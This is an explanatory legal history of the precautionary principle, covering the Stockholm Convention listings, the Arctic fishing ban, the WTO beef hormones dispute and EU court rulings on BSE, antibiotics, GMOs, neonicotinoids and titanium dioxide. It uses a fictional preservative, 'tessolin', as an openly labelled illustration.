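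If the chemical passes, the committee writes a risk profile. Under Article 8.7(a), the proposal goes forward if the committee finds that the chemical's long-range transport is "likely" to lead to significant harm that warrants global action. Under the next sentence, lack of full scientific certainty "shall not prevent the proposal from proceeding". A member therefore cannot stop a proposal merely by pointing to remaining doubt, but the committee must still find that harm is likely. It then examines costs and substitutes before making a recommendation to the conference of all parties, which must decide "in a precautionary manner".

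The insecticide endosulfan took about four years to go through this process. The European Community proposed listing it in 2007. Researchers had found it in Arctic air and wildlife, far from any farm, but committee members disagreed about whether the evidence of harm was sufficient. India, a major producer, opposed the listing. The committee usually works by consensus, but it voted on the screening criteria in 2008, the risk profile in 2009 and the final recommendation in 2010. In April 2011 the conference agreed to ban endosulfan, with temporary exemptions for particular pests on particular crops.

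Such exemptions normally expire after five years unless the conference extends them, while the ban has no end date. A party can opt out of a new listing by objecting within a year, and some countries have declared that no new listing binds them until they ratify it.

The convention does not restrict a chemical until the conference lists it, which favours producers when experts disagree. In 2006 the European Community proposed listing short-chain chlorinated paraffins, which are used in metalworking fluids and plastics. The committee argued for years about whether the evidence justified global action, and the conference did not list them until 2017.

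Under the Stockholm Convention, one country cannot block a listing forever, because the conference can decide by a three-quarters majority if consensus fails. In 2015 it voted to list pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, over India's opposition. The related Rotterdam Convention, under which exporters need an importing country's consent to ship certain hazardous chemicals, requires consensus for every listing. Its scientific committee recommended listing chrysotile asbestos, but a few countries have used the consensus rule to block it at successive meetings since 2006, although it is a proven cause of cancer.

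### A fishery closed before it opened

Until recently, ice covered the high seas of the central Arctic Ocean for most or all of the year. As the ice retreated, governments worried that fleets would arrive before anyone knew which fish lived there. In 2018 the United States, Russia, China, the European Union and six others signed an agreement that bars their vessels from commercial fishing in an area of about 2.8 million square kilometres. It came into force in June 2021.

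The case for the ban rested on the lack of information about the stocks, so nobody had to show that fishing would do damage. The agreement also sets up a joint programme of research and monitoring. The parties meet at least every two years to review the results and consider whether the area could support sustainable fishing. They can then allow it under agreed conservation measures, but only by consensus. Countries outside the agreement remain free to fish there under the general law of the sea.

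The ban lasts for 16 years, until 2037, and then renews for five years at a time unless a party objects. A single government can therefore keep the area closed until 2037 or stop the ban from being renewed. A party that expects to want the fish in the 2030s has little reason to make concessions before then.

The negotiators had an unusual advantage. No commercial fleet was operating in the area, so a ban, unlike a cut in the mackerel catch, cost nobody an existing income. The agreement is good evidence that states, including rivals, can agree to restrict an activity because they know too little about it. It does not show that they would do so once companies had invested heavily in the activity.

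### The high seas biodiversity treaty

The UN treaty on biodiversity beyond national waters, adopted in 2023 and in force since 17 January 2026, applies to far more of the ocean. Article 7 lists "the precautionary principle or precautionary approach, as appropriate" among the ideas that must guide the parties. This wording lets both sides in the old argument over names keep their preferred term. The article sets no threshold and prescribes no measure, but other parts of the treaty contain procedures.

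One of them applies to new activities. A government that plans or authorises an activity on the high seas must screen it if it may have more than a minor or passing effect, or if its effects are "unknown or poorly understood". If the screening gives reasonable grounds to believe that the activity may cause substantial pollution or significant harmful changes, the government must carry out a full environmental impact assessment. The treaty's scientific body can comment, but the government responsible for the activity, which may also stand to profit from it, decides whether it goes ahead.

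The parties decide on marine protected areas together. Any party may propose one, using the best available science and taking precaution into account. The scientific body reviews the proposal, and the conference of the parties can adopt it by a three-quarters majority if it cannot reach consensus. A party then has 120 days to object on limited grounds, such as discrimination, and its objection lapses unless renewed every three years. Emergency measures against serious or irreversible harm last at most two years.

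The conference may not undermine existing international bodies. If a proposed protected area would need a fishing ban in waters a regional fisheries organisation already manages, the conference can recommend the ban, but that organisation's members decide whether to adopt it.

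## The first beef hormones ruling, 1989 to 1999

The beef hormones dispute was about a ban that Europe adopted by itself, whereas the treaties on ozone, dumping and fishing mostly bind governments that agreed to be cautious together. The United States and Canada challenged the ban in the first case that the WTO decided under the SPS Agreement on food safety. Neither had ever agreed to a precautionary rule on the subject. Europe, then formally called the European Communities in the WTO, argued that it did not need their consent because precaution already bound every country.

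### Six hormones and a European ban

Many North American farmers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The dispute concerned six of these hormones. Oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone occur naturally in animals and people, while trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate (MGA) are synthetic. About 70 per cent of American and Canadian beef came from treated cattle, according to Europe's submissions in the case.

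Europe introduced its restrictions in stages, according to the WTO Appellate Body's ruling in the case, *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998). In 1981 European ministers banned the use of hormones in livestock farming and the sale of meat from treated animals. Member states could still allow five of the six hormones, all except MGA, for fattening until scientists had examined them further. In December 1985 ministers adopted a directive banning those five for fattening, but the European Court of Justice annulled it on procedural grounds in February 1988. Two weeks later ministers adopted another directive with the same substantive rules. Europe fully applied the ban to imported meat from 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2012). Vets could still use the natural hormones to treat sick animals and manage breeding.

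Europe had several reasons for the ban. General studies had linked hormones to cancer, and scandals over black-market veterinary drugs had alarmed consumers. Some member states allowed hormones for fattening and others did not, which obstructed the plan for a single European market in beef. The WTO panel that first heard the case also suspected protectionism, because Europe was producing more beef than it could sell. It noted that Europe allowed carbadox, a known carcinogen, in piglet feed and had no surplus of pork.

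The Appellate Body agreed that Europe could not justify treating carbadox so differently. But it found that the public's anxiety about hormones was genuine and that the ban was not a disguised way of keeping out foreign beef (paragraphs 235 to 246), so the outcome depended on Europe's scientific case.

### The Codex vote

The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets international food standards for two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization. Its expert advisers reviewed hormones in the late 1980s and concluded that using them to fatten cattle was safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. In July 1995, member governments adopted standards that accepted five of the six hormones on that condition (Codex Alimentarius Commission, 1995). They set no standard for MGA.

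The vote was 33 to 29, with 7 abstentions, so it would have been a tie if two countries in favour had voted against. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that was critical of the WTO's approach, says in *European Ban on Hormone-Treated Beef Violates World Trade Organization* that Codex is meant to adopt standards by consensus.

Codex standards are recommendations, and in October 1995 a British minister told Parliament that the residue limits Codex adopts do not bind its members (Hansard, 1995). But under the SPS Agreement, in force since January of that year, a government's rules are presumed lawful if they conform to a Codex standard, and a government that wants stricter rules must justify them scientifically. The narrow vote in Rome therefore meant that Europe had to justify its stricter rules, although nearly half of the countries that voted for or against had sided with it.

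In 1997 the panel gave the standards even more weight. It held that rules "based on" a Codex standard must conform to it, and that a government that departs from one must prove its stricter rule is lawful. The Appellate Body reversed both findings. It reasoned that countries had not agreed to turn recommendations into "binding norms" (paragraph 165), and that a complaining government must first make a case that the rule breaks the agreement (paragraphs 102 to 109). This change in the burden of proof helped later defendants more than it helped Europe, because the Appellate Body concluded from the record that the United States and Canada had made such a case.

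### What the SPS Agreement requires

The Appellate Body's decision turned mainly on Articles 3.3 and 5.1, which it read together with the basic rule in Article 2.2:

- Article 2.2 lets governments restrict food only as far as they need to in order to protect life or health. They must rely on scientific principles and may not keep a restriction "without sufficient scientific evidence", except for provisional measures under Article 5.7.
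- Article 3.3 lets a government be stricter than the international standard if it has a scientific justification or has chosen a higher level of protection.
- Article 5.1 requires governments to base their restrictions on a risk assessment, "as appropriate to the circumstances".

An annex defines risk assessment. For food, it means evaluating "the potential for adverse effects" on health from additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms.

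Under these articles, a government may decide to tolerate no tumours from tessolin, the fictional grain preservative, but it still needs an assessment showing that tessolin in bread might cause them.

Europe argued that Article 3.3 gives governments two ways to justify a strict rule, and that one of them, a "scientific justification", does not require a risk assessment under Article 5.1. The Appellate Body conceded that Article 3.3 is "not a model of clarity" but found that both options require a risk assessment (paragraphs 175 to 177). It reasoned that the agreement would otherwise lose its balance between promoting trade and protecting health.

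Europe also argued that ministers had adopted the ban years before the SPS Agreement existed, so they could not have been expected to carry out the assessment it requires. The Appellate Body replied that the agreement covers any restriction still in force after 1 January 1995 (paragraph 128). Governments therefore had to find a scientific basis for many old food laws that legislators had passed without one.

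### Europe's appeal to customary law

Europe argued that precaution had become a rule of customary international law, or at least a general principle of law, and that panels should read Article 5.1 accordingly. It chose not to rely on Article 5.7. Under Europe's reading of Article 5.1, a government could be cautious both when it assessed a risk and when it decided how to respond, without waiting for scientists worldwide to agree on the size of the danger or for most other countries to share its view.

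The United States denied that precaution was customary law, calling it an "approach" whose content varies with the context. It argued that the SPS Agreement already allows for precaution in Article 5.7 and in each country's right to choose its level of protection. In any case, it said, invoking a principle "cannot create a risk assessment where there is none" (paragraph 43). Canada was more sympathetic, describing precaution as an emerging principle that might one day become part of general international law. Both countries had accepted Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration five years earlier, so they disputed precaution's legal force more than the idea itself.

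The Appellate Body considered the argument in paragraphs 120 to 125 and declined to decide the principle's status. It observed that scholars disagreed about that status, and that it was "less than clear" whether WTO members had widely accepted the principle as general or customary law. It thought it "unnecessary, and probably imprudent" to take a position on this "important, but abstract, question" (paragraph 123). In a footnote, it added that the International Court of Justice had not named precaution among the new norms of environmental law when it ruled on a Danube dam project a few months earlier.

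In paragraph 124, the Appellate Body said that the precautionary principle had not been written into the SPS Agreement as an excuse for measures that break other provisions. It found the principle reflected in Article 5.7, and also in the preamble and Article 3.3, which let a country choose more protection than international standards provide. A panel deciding whether a government has sufficient evidence should remember that responsible governments commonly act with "prudence and precaution" when people could suffer irreversible harm, such as death. But the panel must still give the agreement's words their normal meaning unless the agreement contains "a clear textual directive" to do otherwise. The Appellate Body therefore concluded in paragraph 125 that the principle does not override Article 5.1, or Article 5.2, which lists what a risk assessment should take into account.

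The refusal to rule on customary law probably did Europe little harm. The panel had found that even if precaution was customary law, it could not override the explicit wording of the agreement, and the Appellate Body upheld that finding. Countries can generally agree among themselves on a treaty rule more specific than custom, and here they had agreed to base food restrictions on risk assessments.

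The phrase "a clear textual directive" matters more for treaty negotiators because it suggests that they can make precaution a defence by writing it into the operative text. The remark about prudence had less effect, at least in this case. The Appellate Body did not mention the point again when it weighed the evidence on cancer.

### What Europe won

The panel had looked for an "identifiable risk" and had dismissed an estimate of up to one cancer in a million as "not a scientifically identified risk". The Appellate Body found this too strict. The agreement's definition refers to the "potential" for harm, which means that harm is possible, not probable (paragraph 184). Nor does the agreement set a minimum size for the risk (paragraph 186). A government may therefore act against a one-in-a-million risk.

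In the same paragraph, the Appellate Body also set a limit, holding that "theoretical uncertainty" is not the kind of risk that governments are supposed to assess. This uncertainty always remains, because scientists can never prove that a substance will not do harm. A careful study that found tumours in rats fed tessolin could be evidence of a possible risk, but the mere fact that nobody can rule out harm from tessolin would not be.

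A risk assessment may also go beyond what scientists can measure in a laboratory and cover risks in "the real world where people live and work and die" (paragraph 187). Europe had argued that some farmers would misuse hormones, for example by ignoring the rules on dosage or slaughtering animals too soon after treatment, and that inspectors would struggle to catch them. The panel had classed these problems as risk management, a matter of policy with no place in a scientific assessment. The Appellate Body pointed out that the agreement does not mention risk management, and allowed governments to assess the danger of misuse along with the danger of the substance itself (paragraphs 205 and 206).

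The ruling gave governments some freedom in how they use a risk assessment. They may rely on one done by another country or an international organisation, and need not show that their legislators read it before voting (paragraphs 189 and 190). The assessment has to "reasonably support" the restriction, but its conclusions need not match the restriction exactly (paragraph 193). It may also report a minority view. The Appellate Body noted that most governments follow mainstream science, but that "equally responsible and representative governments" may act in good faith on a divergent opinion from qualified and respected scientists (paragraph 194). The case for doing so is especially strong when the danger is imminent and could kill people.

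Europe wanted panels to defer to any government whose reading of the science was plausible. The Appellate Body accepted that panels are poorly suited to redoing a government's investigation, but it would not let them simply trust the result. Panels must make an "objective assessment of the facts" (paragraph 117). In practice, three trade specialists question scientists and decide which studies are relevant.

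Even so, the ruling does not require proof of harm. It lets a government defend a ban with an assessment that finds a small risk, relies on a minority scientific view, or concludes only that harm is possible.

### Why the ban still failed

Some of Europe's studies addressed the relevant question, whether using hormones to fatten cattle was safe. They included a 1982 report by Europe's own scientific committees and the reports of the Codex advisers. According to the panel, all these studies concluded that the practice was safe, and most of them assumed that farmers followed good practice. The Appellate Body agreed that these studies did not rationally support a ban (paragraph 197). Other studies found a danger but addressed a different question.

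Europe therefore relied heavily on a 1987 review by the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer, and on articles and opinions by individual scientists. These sources showed that hormones of this kind can cause cancer, but they did not cover the residues that remain in meat when farmers use the hormones to fatten cattle. The Appellate Body called the sources relevant but not "sufficiently specific to the case at hand" (paragraph 200).

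The specificity requirement comes from this ruling. It says that a risk assessment must examine the particular harm that the restriction is meant to prevent. Europe called the distinction between general and specific studies arbitrary, but the Appellate Body based it on the agreement's definition of a risk assessment, which refers to harm from substances in food.

The requirement also has a scientific basis. People's bodies make some of these hormones, and the panel noted that eggs and broccoli contain more natural hormones than farmers' treatments leave in beef. So a study showing that oestradiol can cause cancer does not establish that a small extra amount raises the risk. Europe might have shown this with research suggesting that no dose is low enough to be harmless, together with an estimate of how much extra hormone people eat, but it had not submitted an assessment that did so.

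One of the panel's scientific advisers, Dr Lucier, estimated that one in every million women would get breast cancer from eating meat from cattle treated with hormones as prescribed. About 110,000 of those million women would get breast cancer overall, and Lucier estimated that perhaps several thousand of those cases were related to oestrogens from outside the body, including those in ordinary food. The Appellate Body calculated in a footnote that the risk from treated meat could mean up to 371 cancers in the European Union, which had 371 million people. Because Lucier's estimate was for women, about half that number would be more accurate.

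The Appellate Body set the estimate aside because it did not come from research that Lucier had done or supervised on residues in meat from treated cattle. It held that one such opinion could not outweigh the studies that had examined those residues (paragraph 198). It did not reject the estimate because the risk was small. The Appellate Body was willing to accept minority views from scientists who had "investigated the particular issue at hand" (paragraph 194), but Lucier's estimate did not meet that condition. A published study that reached the same figure would have been much harder to dismiss.

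Europe had even less evidence on MGA. It cited the cancer agency's review of progestins, a group of hormones whose action MGA imitates. But nothing in the record showed how closely MGA resembles them, or what its residues do to people who eat the meat. One of the panel's advisers called MGA a "real risk", and another, Lucier, described it as about 30 times more potent than progesterone. These remarks did not amount to a risk assessment, and the Appellate Body found "an almost complete absence of evidence" (paragraph 201).

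The United States and Canada had assessed the hormone MGA before they approved it, but they declined to share the studies because the data were confidential. Europe argued that the panel should have requested the studies, but the Appellate Body ruled that the panel had no duty to do so (paragraph 136). This part of the ruling is the most worrying for importing countries, because Europe lost for lack of an assessment while the exporters held the data. Article 5.7 might have covered a hormone with so little public evidence, but Europe had not invoked it.

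The argument about misuse was perhaps Europe's best chance of winning. Most of the studies that found hormones safe assumed good practice, and the United States and Canada accepted that without it the hormones "may or may not be 'safe'" (paragraph 206). But Europe had not assessed how likely misuse was or how it would affect people's health. A European Parliament committee had investigated misuse in the late 1980s, but Europe did not give the panel the committee's evidence. One paper from a 1995 scientific conference discussed misuse systematically but offered only a theoretical framework. Evidence on how American farmers actually used hormones, and how much treated meat got past European inspectors, might have changed the result.

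The Appellate Body concluded that no risk assessment before the panel reasonably supported the ban. The ban therefore broke Article 5.1, and so also Article 3.3 (paragraphs 208 and 209). The Appellate Body did not rule that hormones are safe. It also did not decide whether Europe had "sufficient scientific evidence" under Article 2.2, because it saw no need to.

News reports could blur these distinctions. When the panel's interim report appeared, for instance, the FAO's *European Ban on Hormone-Treated Cattle Rejected by WTO* (1997) reported that the panel had rejected the ban "because it is not based on scientific evidence". Europe ultimately lost for a narrower reason. It had evidence that hormones could be dangerous, but no assessment connecting that danger to the meat it had banned.

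### The price of keeping the ban

Europe could present the ruling as a partial victory. In 1998 the University of Reading published a notice emphasising that the Appellate Body had recognised governments' "sovereign and autonomous right" to set their own level of protection. The Appellate Body called the right autonomous but added that it is not "absolute or unqualified" (paragraph 173).

WTO members adopted the ruling on 13 February 1998, and an arbitration award, *European Communities* (Lacarte-Muró, 1998), gave Europe 15 months from that date to comply. By the deadline of 13 May 1999, Europe had neither lifted the ban nor produced an assessment that supported one. Within a week, the United States and Canada had both asked for permission to retaliate. Europe objected to the amounts they requested, and the members of the original panel returned as arbitrators to set them.

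Their American award, the WTO's *European Communities* (1999), estimates what the United States would have sold if Europe had lifted the ban on the day of the deadline. For high-quality beef, Europe had a quota of 11,500 tonnes a year at a reduced tariff, which American and Canadian exporters shared. The arbitrators assumed that exporters would fill it and that the American share would be 92 per cent, at $5,342 a tonne. They then subtracted the hormone-free beef that Americans could sell despite the ban:

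(11,500 × 0.92 × $5,342) − $23.9 million = $32.7 million

Edible offal, such as livers and tongues, had no quota. The arbitrators started from average American exports in 1986 to 1988 and reduced that figure by 18.4 per cent because Europeans were eating less offal. After smaller adjustments, they put the loss at $84.1 million, nearly three quarters of the award. They rejected as too speculative a further claim of $20.1 million for sales that American marketing campaigns might have generated.

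The arbitrators used much the same method in the Canadian award, the WTO's *European Communities* (1999), issued on the same day, 12 July 1999. In both cases they chose an amount well below the complainant's claim and well above Europe's estimate.

| Complainant | Claim per year | Europe's estimate | Award per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | US$202 million | US$53.3 million | US$116.8 million |
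| Canada | C$75 million | C$3.5 million | C$11.3 million |

The awards capped the value of European goods on which the two countries could raise tariffs each year. The United States planned tariffs of 100 per cent. It had listed products worth about $918 million a year, including Roquefort cheese, truffles, mustard, chocolate and motorcycles, and could choose any of them up to its cap. Europe asked the arbitrators to make the United States name its choices in advance, but the arbitrators found no rule that required it. The producers of these goods had no part in the hormone ban, though they could press their own governments to end it.

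The United States went ahead with higher tariffs, and Europe kept the ban. In 2003 Europe made the ban on oestradiol-17β permanent and the bans on the other five hormones provisional, which led to a second Appellate Body ruling in 2008 and then a settlement. According to the Congressional Research Service (2014), Europe was still refusing hormone-treated beef 16 years after losing the case.

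## Precaution in European Union law, 1998 to 2026

Europe failed to persuade the WTO that precaution binds every country, but precaution is binding law inside the European Union. A company can ask judges to annul a restriction that lacks a scientific basis, and an environmental group can ask them to rule that a government has been less cautious than the law requires.

Two courts in Luxembourg hear these cases. Companies challenge EU measures in the General Court, called the Court of First Instance until 2009. The loser can appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice, which also answers national courts' questions about what EU rules mean and whether they are valid. Most of the disputed measures come from the European Commission, the EU's executive, or the Council, where national ministers meet.

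### The treaty and the Commission's guidelines

The principle's treaty basis is Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the successor to the provision that the Maastricht Treaty amended in 1992. It requires environmental policy to be based on the precautionary principle, along with prevention, tackling damage at its source and making polluters pay. It still does not define precaution.

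Although Article 191 is about the environment, most of the leading cases concern health. In 2002 the Court of First Instance declared precaution a general principle of Community law that requires authorities to take appropriate measures (Federico Ferri, *Nordic Journal of European Law*, 2025). The precautionary clause in the General Food Law of the same year, Article 7, allows provisional restrictions until better evidence arrives if an assessment of the available information shows possible harm but scientific uncertainty remains.

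The hormones ruling pushed the European Commission to publish its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which explains what the Commission meant by precaution. It is guidance and does not change the law, but judges have relied on it. In it, the Commission called precaution a "full-fledged and general principle of international law", which the Appellate Body had declined to say two years earlier.

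Under the guidelines, officials start with a scientific evaluation "as complete as possible". They should at least attempt the four usual steps of a risk assessment. For tessolin, the fictional grain preservative, scientists would ask whether it can cause tumours, at what doses, how much of it people eat, and how likely and serious the harm is. If the answers leave the risk too uncertain, politicians decide whether society should accept it. They may restrict the product, fund research, warn the public or do nothing.

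Any restriction should meet five conditions:

- **Proportionality.** The restriction must fit the chosen level of protection and must not aim at zero risk. Officials should consider milder options, such as a lower limit on tessolin residues, though a ban is sometimes the only possible response.
- **Non-discrimination.** Comparable situations call for the same treatment, so a ban could not apply only to imported grain.
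- **Consistency.** The restriction should resemble those already in force in similar fields where the data are complete.
- **Costs and benefits.** Officials must compare acting with not acting, in the short and long term. They should include an economic analysis where feasible, but health counts for more than money.
- **Review.** Officials must re-examine the restriction as the science develops. They may keep it for as long as the data are incomplete and the risk is too high for society to accept, so it needs no expiry date.

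On zero risk, the guidelines are stricter than the SPS Agreement, which allows that target.

The Commission also wanted each restriction to make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must already do this because they need approval before they can sell. For most other products, consumers and their associations have to demonstrate the danger, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*. Authorities may shift the burden to the producer in a particular case, but not as a general rule.

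### Mad cow disease, 1998

The Court of Justice had allowed cautious national food laws long before they were called precautionary. In 1981, for example, it let the Netherlands ban an antibiotic in processed cheese, although research on the risk was inconclusive.

In March 1996 scientists advising the British government reported a new variant of a fatal human brain disease. They thought the most likely cause was exposure to cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. A week later the Commission banned exports of British cattle and beef. Nobody had proved that BSE could pass to people, and Britain asked the Court of Justice to annul the ban.

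The European Court of Justice upheld the Commission's ban on British beef exports in May 1998, three months after WTO members adopted the hormones ruling. It held that EU institutions need not wait "until the reality and seriousness of those risks become fully apparent" (paragraph 99). The judges did not name the precautionary principle, but they cited the treaty's environmental provisions in support. The case didn't show how little evidence would be enough, because the Commission had evidence of a probable link to an incurable disease that was already killing people.

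### Antibiotics in animal feed, 2002

In December 1998, the Council banned four antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed in small doses to speed growth. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance on to people, so that some human medicines would stop working. Pfizer was the world's only producer of one of these antibiotics, virginiamycin, and Alpharma was Europe's largest supplier of another, bacitracin zinc. Both companies asked the Court of First Instance to annul the ban.

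Denmark had already banned virginiamycin based on a report from its veterinary laboratory. The laboratory conceded that there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors did not yet use that class of antibiotic. In July 1998 the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the evidence did not justify a ban. Segnana (2002) reports in *The Precautionary Principle* that the committee thought a full risk assessment was impossible without figures on how much resistance people acquired from livestock. Days later Denmark submitted an experiment on live rats as further evidence of the transfer of resistance, but the committee dismissed it as adding nothing new.

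The Council banned virginiamycin against the advice of its own experts, and in September 2002 the court upheld the ban. It reasoned that scientists can only advise, because they have "neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibilities". An institution may reject their opinion if it examines all the relevant evidence carefully and impartially, including the experts' reasoning, and gives reasons of at least the same scientific quality as theirs.

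The judgment also contains the best-known limit on precaution in EU law. A restriction may not rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" (paragraph 143). There must be some probability of harm, so the court, like the Commission, ruled out a target of zero risk. But an authority doesn't need conclusive evidence, and it may act before a full assessment is possible if the danger exceeds the level it has decided to tolerate (paragraph 382).

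The court's rule against relying on hypothetical risk is close to the Appellate Body's rule that "theoretical uncertainty" does not justify a restriction. The court and the Appellate Body differ more on how specific the evidence must be. Nobody had asked the scientific committee about bacitracin zinc before the Council banned it. The court still accepted the ban, because the Council had reliable reports on antibiotic resistance in general and opinions on related products (court press release, reprinted by Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives*, 2002). A WTO panel might well have rejected that inference, since general studies had not been enough in the hormones case.

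Two months later the same court annulled the Commission's decisions to withdraw a group of appetite suppressants from the market. The Commission had approved the drugs in 1996 and changed its mind in 2000 on data that were "strictly identical", according to the *Judgment of the Court of First Instance in Joined Cases T-74/00, T-76/00*. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2003 because the Commission had lacked the power to withdraw the drugs, so it never confirmed the lower court's reasoning about old data.

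### National bans and partial restrictions, 2003 to 2017

National governments must also justify precautions that depart from EU rules. In August 2000 Italy suspended sales of foods made from four types of genetically modified maize. Companies had introduced these foods through a simplified procedure for products similar to existing ones. Italy's own health institute had found no sign of risk to consumers, but the government thought the procedure had not examined the foods thoroughly enough.

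Monsanto and other companies challenged the suspension in an Italian court, which put questions to the Court of Justice. In 2003 the Court of Justice ruled that Italy could not rely on a general worry about the procedure. Italy needed a risk assessment as complete as possible in the circumstances, and "specific evidence" from which it could reasonably conclude that the suspension was necessary (paragraph 113). The evidence could leave some scientific uncertainty. The Italian court was left to decide whether the government had met this standard.

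Italy lost a later dispute because of the wording of an EU regulation. It had banned growing a genetically modified maize that the EU had authorised, and prosecuted a farmer, Giorgio Fidenato, for planting it. The regulation allowed emergency measures only if it was "evident" that a product was likely to pose a serious risk. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that the precautionary principle could not loosen that condition, much as the Appellate Body had put the treaty's wording before the principle in the hormones case.

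In the *Gowan* case of 2010, the Court of Justice upheld partial restrictions on fenarimol, a fungicide that scientists suspected of disrupting hormones. Scientists had not yet agreed on how to test for such effects, so the Commission approved it only for certain crops and for 18 months, when the maximum was ten years. A company that sold fenarimol objected that the official assessments had been favourable. The Court accepted that the studies were inconclusive, but held that an authority may act if real harm to health remains likely should the risk materialise. The short approval was also suitable because the Commission could reconsider once better tests existed.

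The Court of Justice can uphold even severe precautionary measures. *Xylella fastidiosa*, a bacterium that insects spread between plants, appeared in the olive groves of southern Italy in 2013. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food, found a correlation between the bacterium and the trees' rapid drying out, but no proof that the bacterium caused it. The Commission still ordered Italy to remove every plant that could host the bacterium within 100 metres of an infected one, including plants with no symptoms. The Court upheld the order in 2016 because EFSA had identified a risk to the whole EU.

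### Gene-edited crops, 2018

In the *Confédération paysanne* case, the side asking for more precaution won. Plant breeders have long used chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations, and a 2001 EU directive exempts this method, called mutagenesis, from the rules on genetically modified organisms. A French farmers' union and several other associations argued that the exemption should not cover newer techniques, such as gene editing, which change a plant's genes at chosen points. According to Bristows' *Are organisms that are the product of mutagenesis subject to the GMO*, the French court that heard the case considered it impossible to determine how risky the new techniques were.

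In July 2018 the Court of Justice limited the exemption to techniques with a long safety record. The judges reasoned that the new techniques could have the same effects as inserting foreign genes and could produce new varieties much faster and in far greater numbers than older methods, according to Agence Europe's *ECJ says EU rules apply to new GMOs made using certain mutagenesis*. In their view, a wider exemption would have disregarded the precautionary principle.

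Scientists called the decision "absurd" and "catastrophic". Stefan Jansson, a Swedish plant scientist who was growing a gene-edited cabbage, objected that it had become a GMO overnight although "It's still the same plant" (EU Law Analysis, 2018). His objection has force because a plant's effects depend on its genes, not on how a breeder changed them. The court required developers to put gene-edited crops through a risk assessment and get authorisation before selling them, but it did not ban the crops or find them dangerous. The lack of a safety record therefore counted against the developers.

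Legislators can reverse such an interpretation. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of these rules.

### Pesticides and bees, 2013 to 2023

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that farmers often apply to seeds, and traces of them reach the pollen and nectar of the grown plant. In March 2012 two studies in the journal *Science* suggested that ordinary levels of exposure could seriously weaken honeybee and bumblebee colonies. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) first concluded that scientists needed to test other exposure levels. In January 2013, after a fuller review, it identified high acute risks to bees from dust, nectar and pollen in several crops. It also listed many gaps in the data, including on the long-term survival of colonies (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Bayer CropScience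 and Bayer v Commission*, 2021).

In May 2013 the Commission banned most uses of three neonicotinoids on about 100 crops, including maize and oilseed rape, with exceptions for greenhouses and for spraying after flowering. Bayer lost its challenge in the General Court in 2018 and its appeal in 2021. According to Insurance Journal (2021), a Bayer spokesperson complained that the judges had given the Commission "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence, which need not even be new.

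The complaint is fair about opening a review, which the pesticide regulation lets the Commission do at any time. To restrict a substance, however, the Commission must conclude that it no longer meets the conditions for approval. One condition is that an assessment must establish that bees will have negligible exposure or that their colonies will suffer no unacceptable effects. This puts the burden of proof on the producer, so gaps in the evidence count against the pesticide, and Bayer was objecting to the legislation as much as to the judges' ruling.

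On the day in 2018 when Bayer lost in the General Court, the chemical company BASF won there. The court annulled most of the Commission's restrictions on BASF's insecticide fipronil, which were also meant to protect bees, because the Commission had not compared the consequences of acting and not acting. In Bayer's case, the court accepted that the Commission had made this comparison. So the condition on costs and benefits, which began as guidance in the 2000 Communication, can decide a case. But the court asked only whether the Commission had done the analysis.

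In 2018 the EU extended the neonicotinoid ban to all outdoor crops, but some governments bypassed it through an emergency clause in the pesticide regulation. The clause lets a member state authorise a product for up to 120 days if a danger to crops "cannot be contained by any other reasonable means". Ferri notes that some states used it for the same products year after year, until the exception became routine. In autumn 2018 Belgium used it to allow the sale and sowing of treated seeds, including sugar beet.

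Pesticide Action Network Europe (PAN Europe), another environmental group and a beekeeper sued the Belgian state. In January 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a government may not use the emergency clause to allow seeds treated with a substance the Commission has expressly banned for treating those seeds. Within days France dropped its plan to permit treated beet seeds for a third year.

In both *Confédération paysanne* and *PAN Europe*, the judges used precaution to choose the stricter reading of an existing law. They did not order anyone to restrict a product based on the principle alone. Campaigners are therefore most likely to win when a government is interpreting existing legislation too loosely.

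### The titanium dioxide classification, 2016 to 2025

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment in paint, medicines and toys. In 2016 France proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. The European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee supported the weaker label of "suspected" carcinogen, which the Commission adopted in 2019 for powders containing at least 1 per cent very fine particles. Manufacturers and users of the pigment sued over the classification.

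The committee had relied heavily on an experiment in which rats developed lung tumours after breathing the dust. Such a result means little if the rats inhaled so much that their lungs could no longer clear it, because overload can cause tumours. The committee therefore estimated how much space the dust took up in the rats' lungs, using the density of single particles. But the particles stick together in clumps that contain gaps, so a clump is less dense than a single particle. The same weight of dust therefore takes up more space, and the lungs may have been more overloaded than the committee calculated.

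In November 2022 the General Court annulled the classification after finding that the committee had used the wrong density. France and the Commission appealed. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice to reverse the annulment. She argued that courts "are not scientists and cannot become scientists", and should leave such choices to the Commission unless its view was scientifically impossible.

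On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice agreed that the General Court had gone too far in deciding for itself which density was right, but it upheld the annulment because the committee had not taken all the relevant factors into account (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium*, 2025). An authority must be able to show that it "actually exercised" its discretion (paragraph 107). Nothing in the committee's opinion showed that it had considered the clumping when it chose the density (paragraph 121), and scientific uncertainty did not excuse the omission (paragraph 123).

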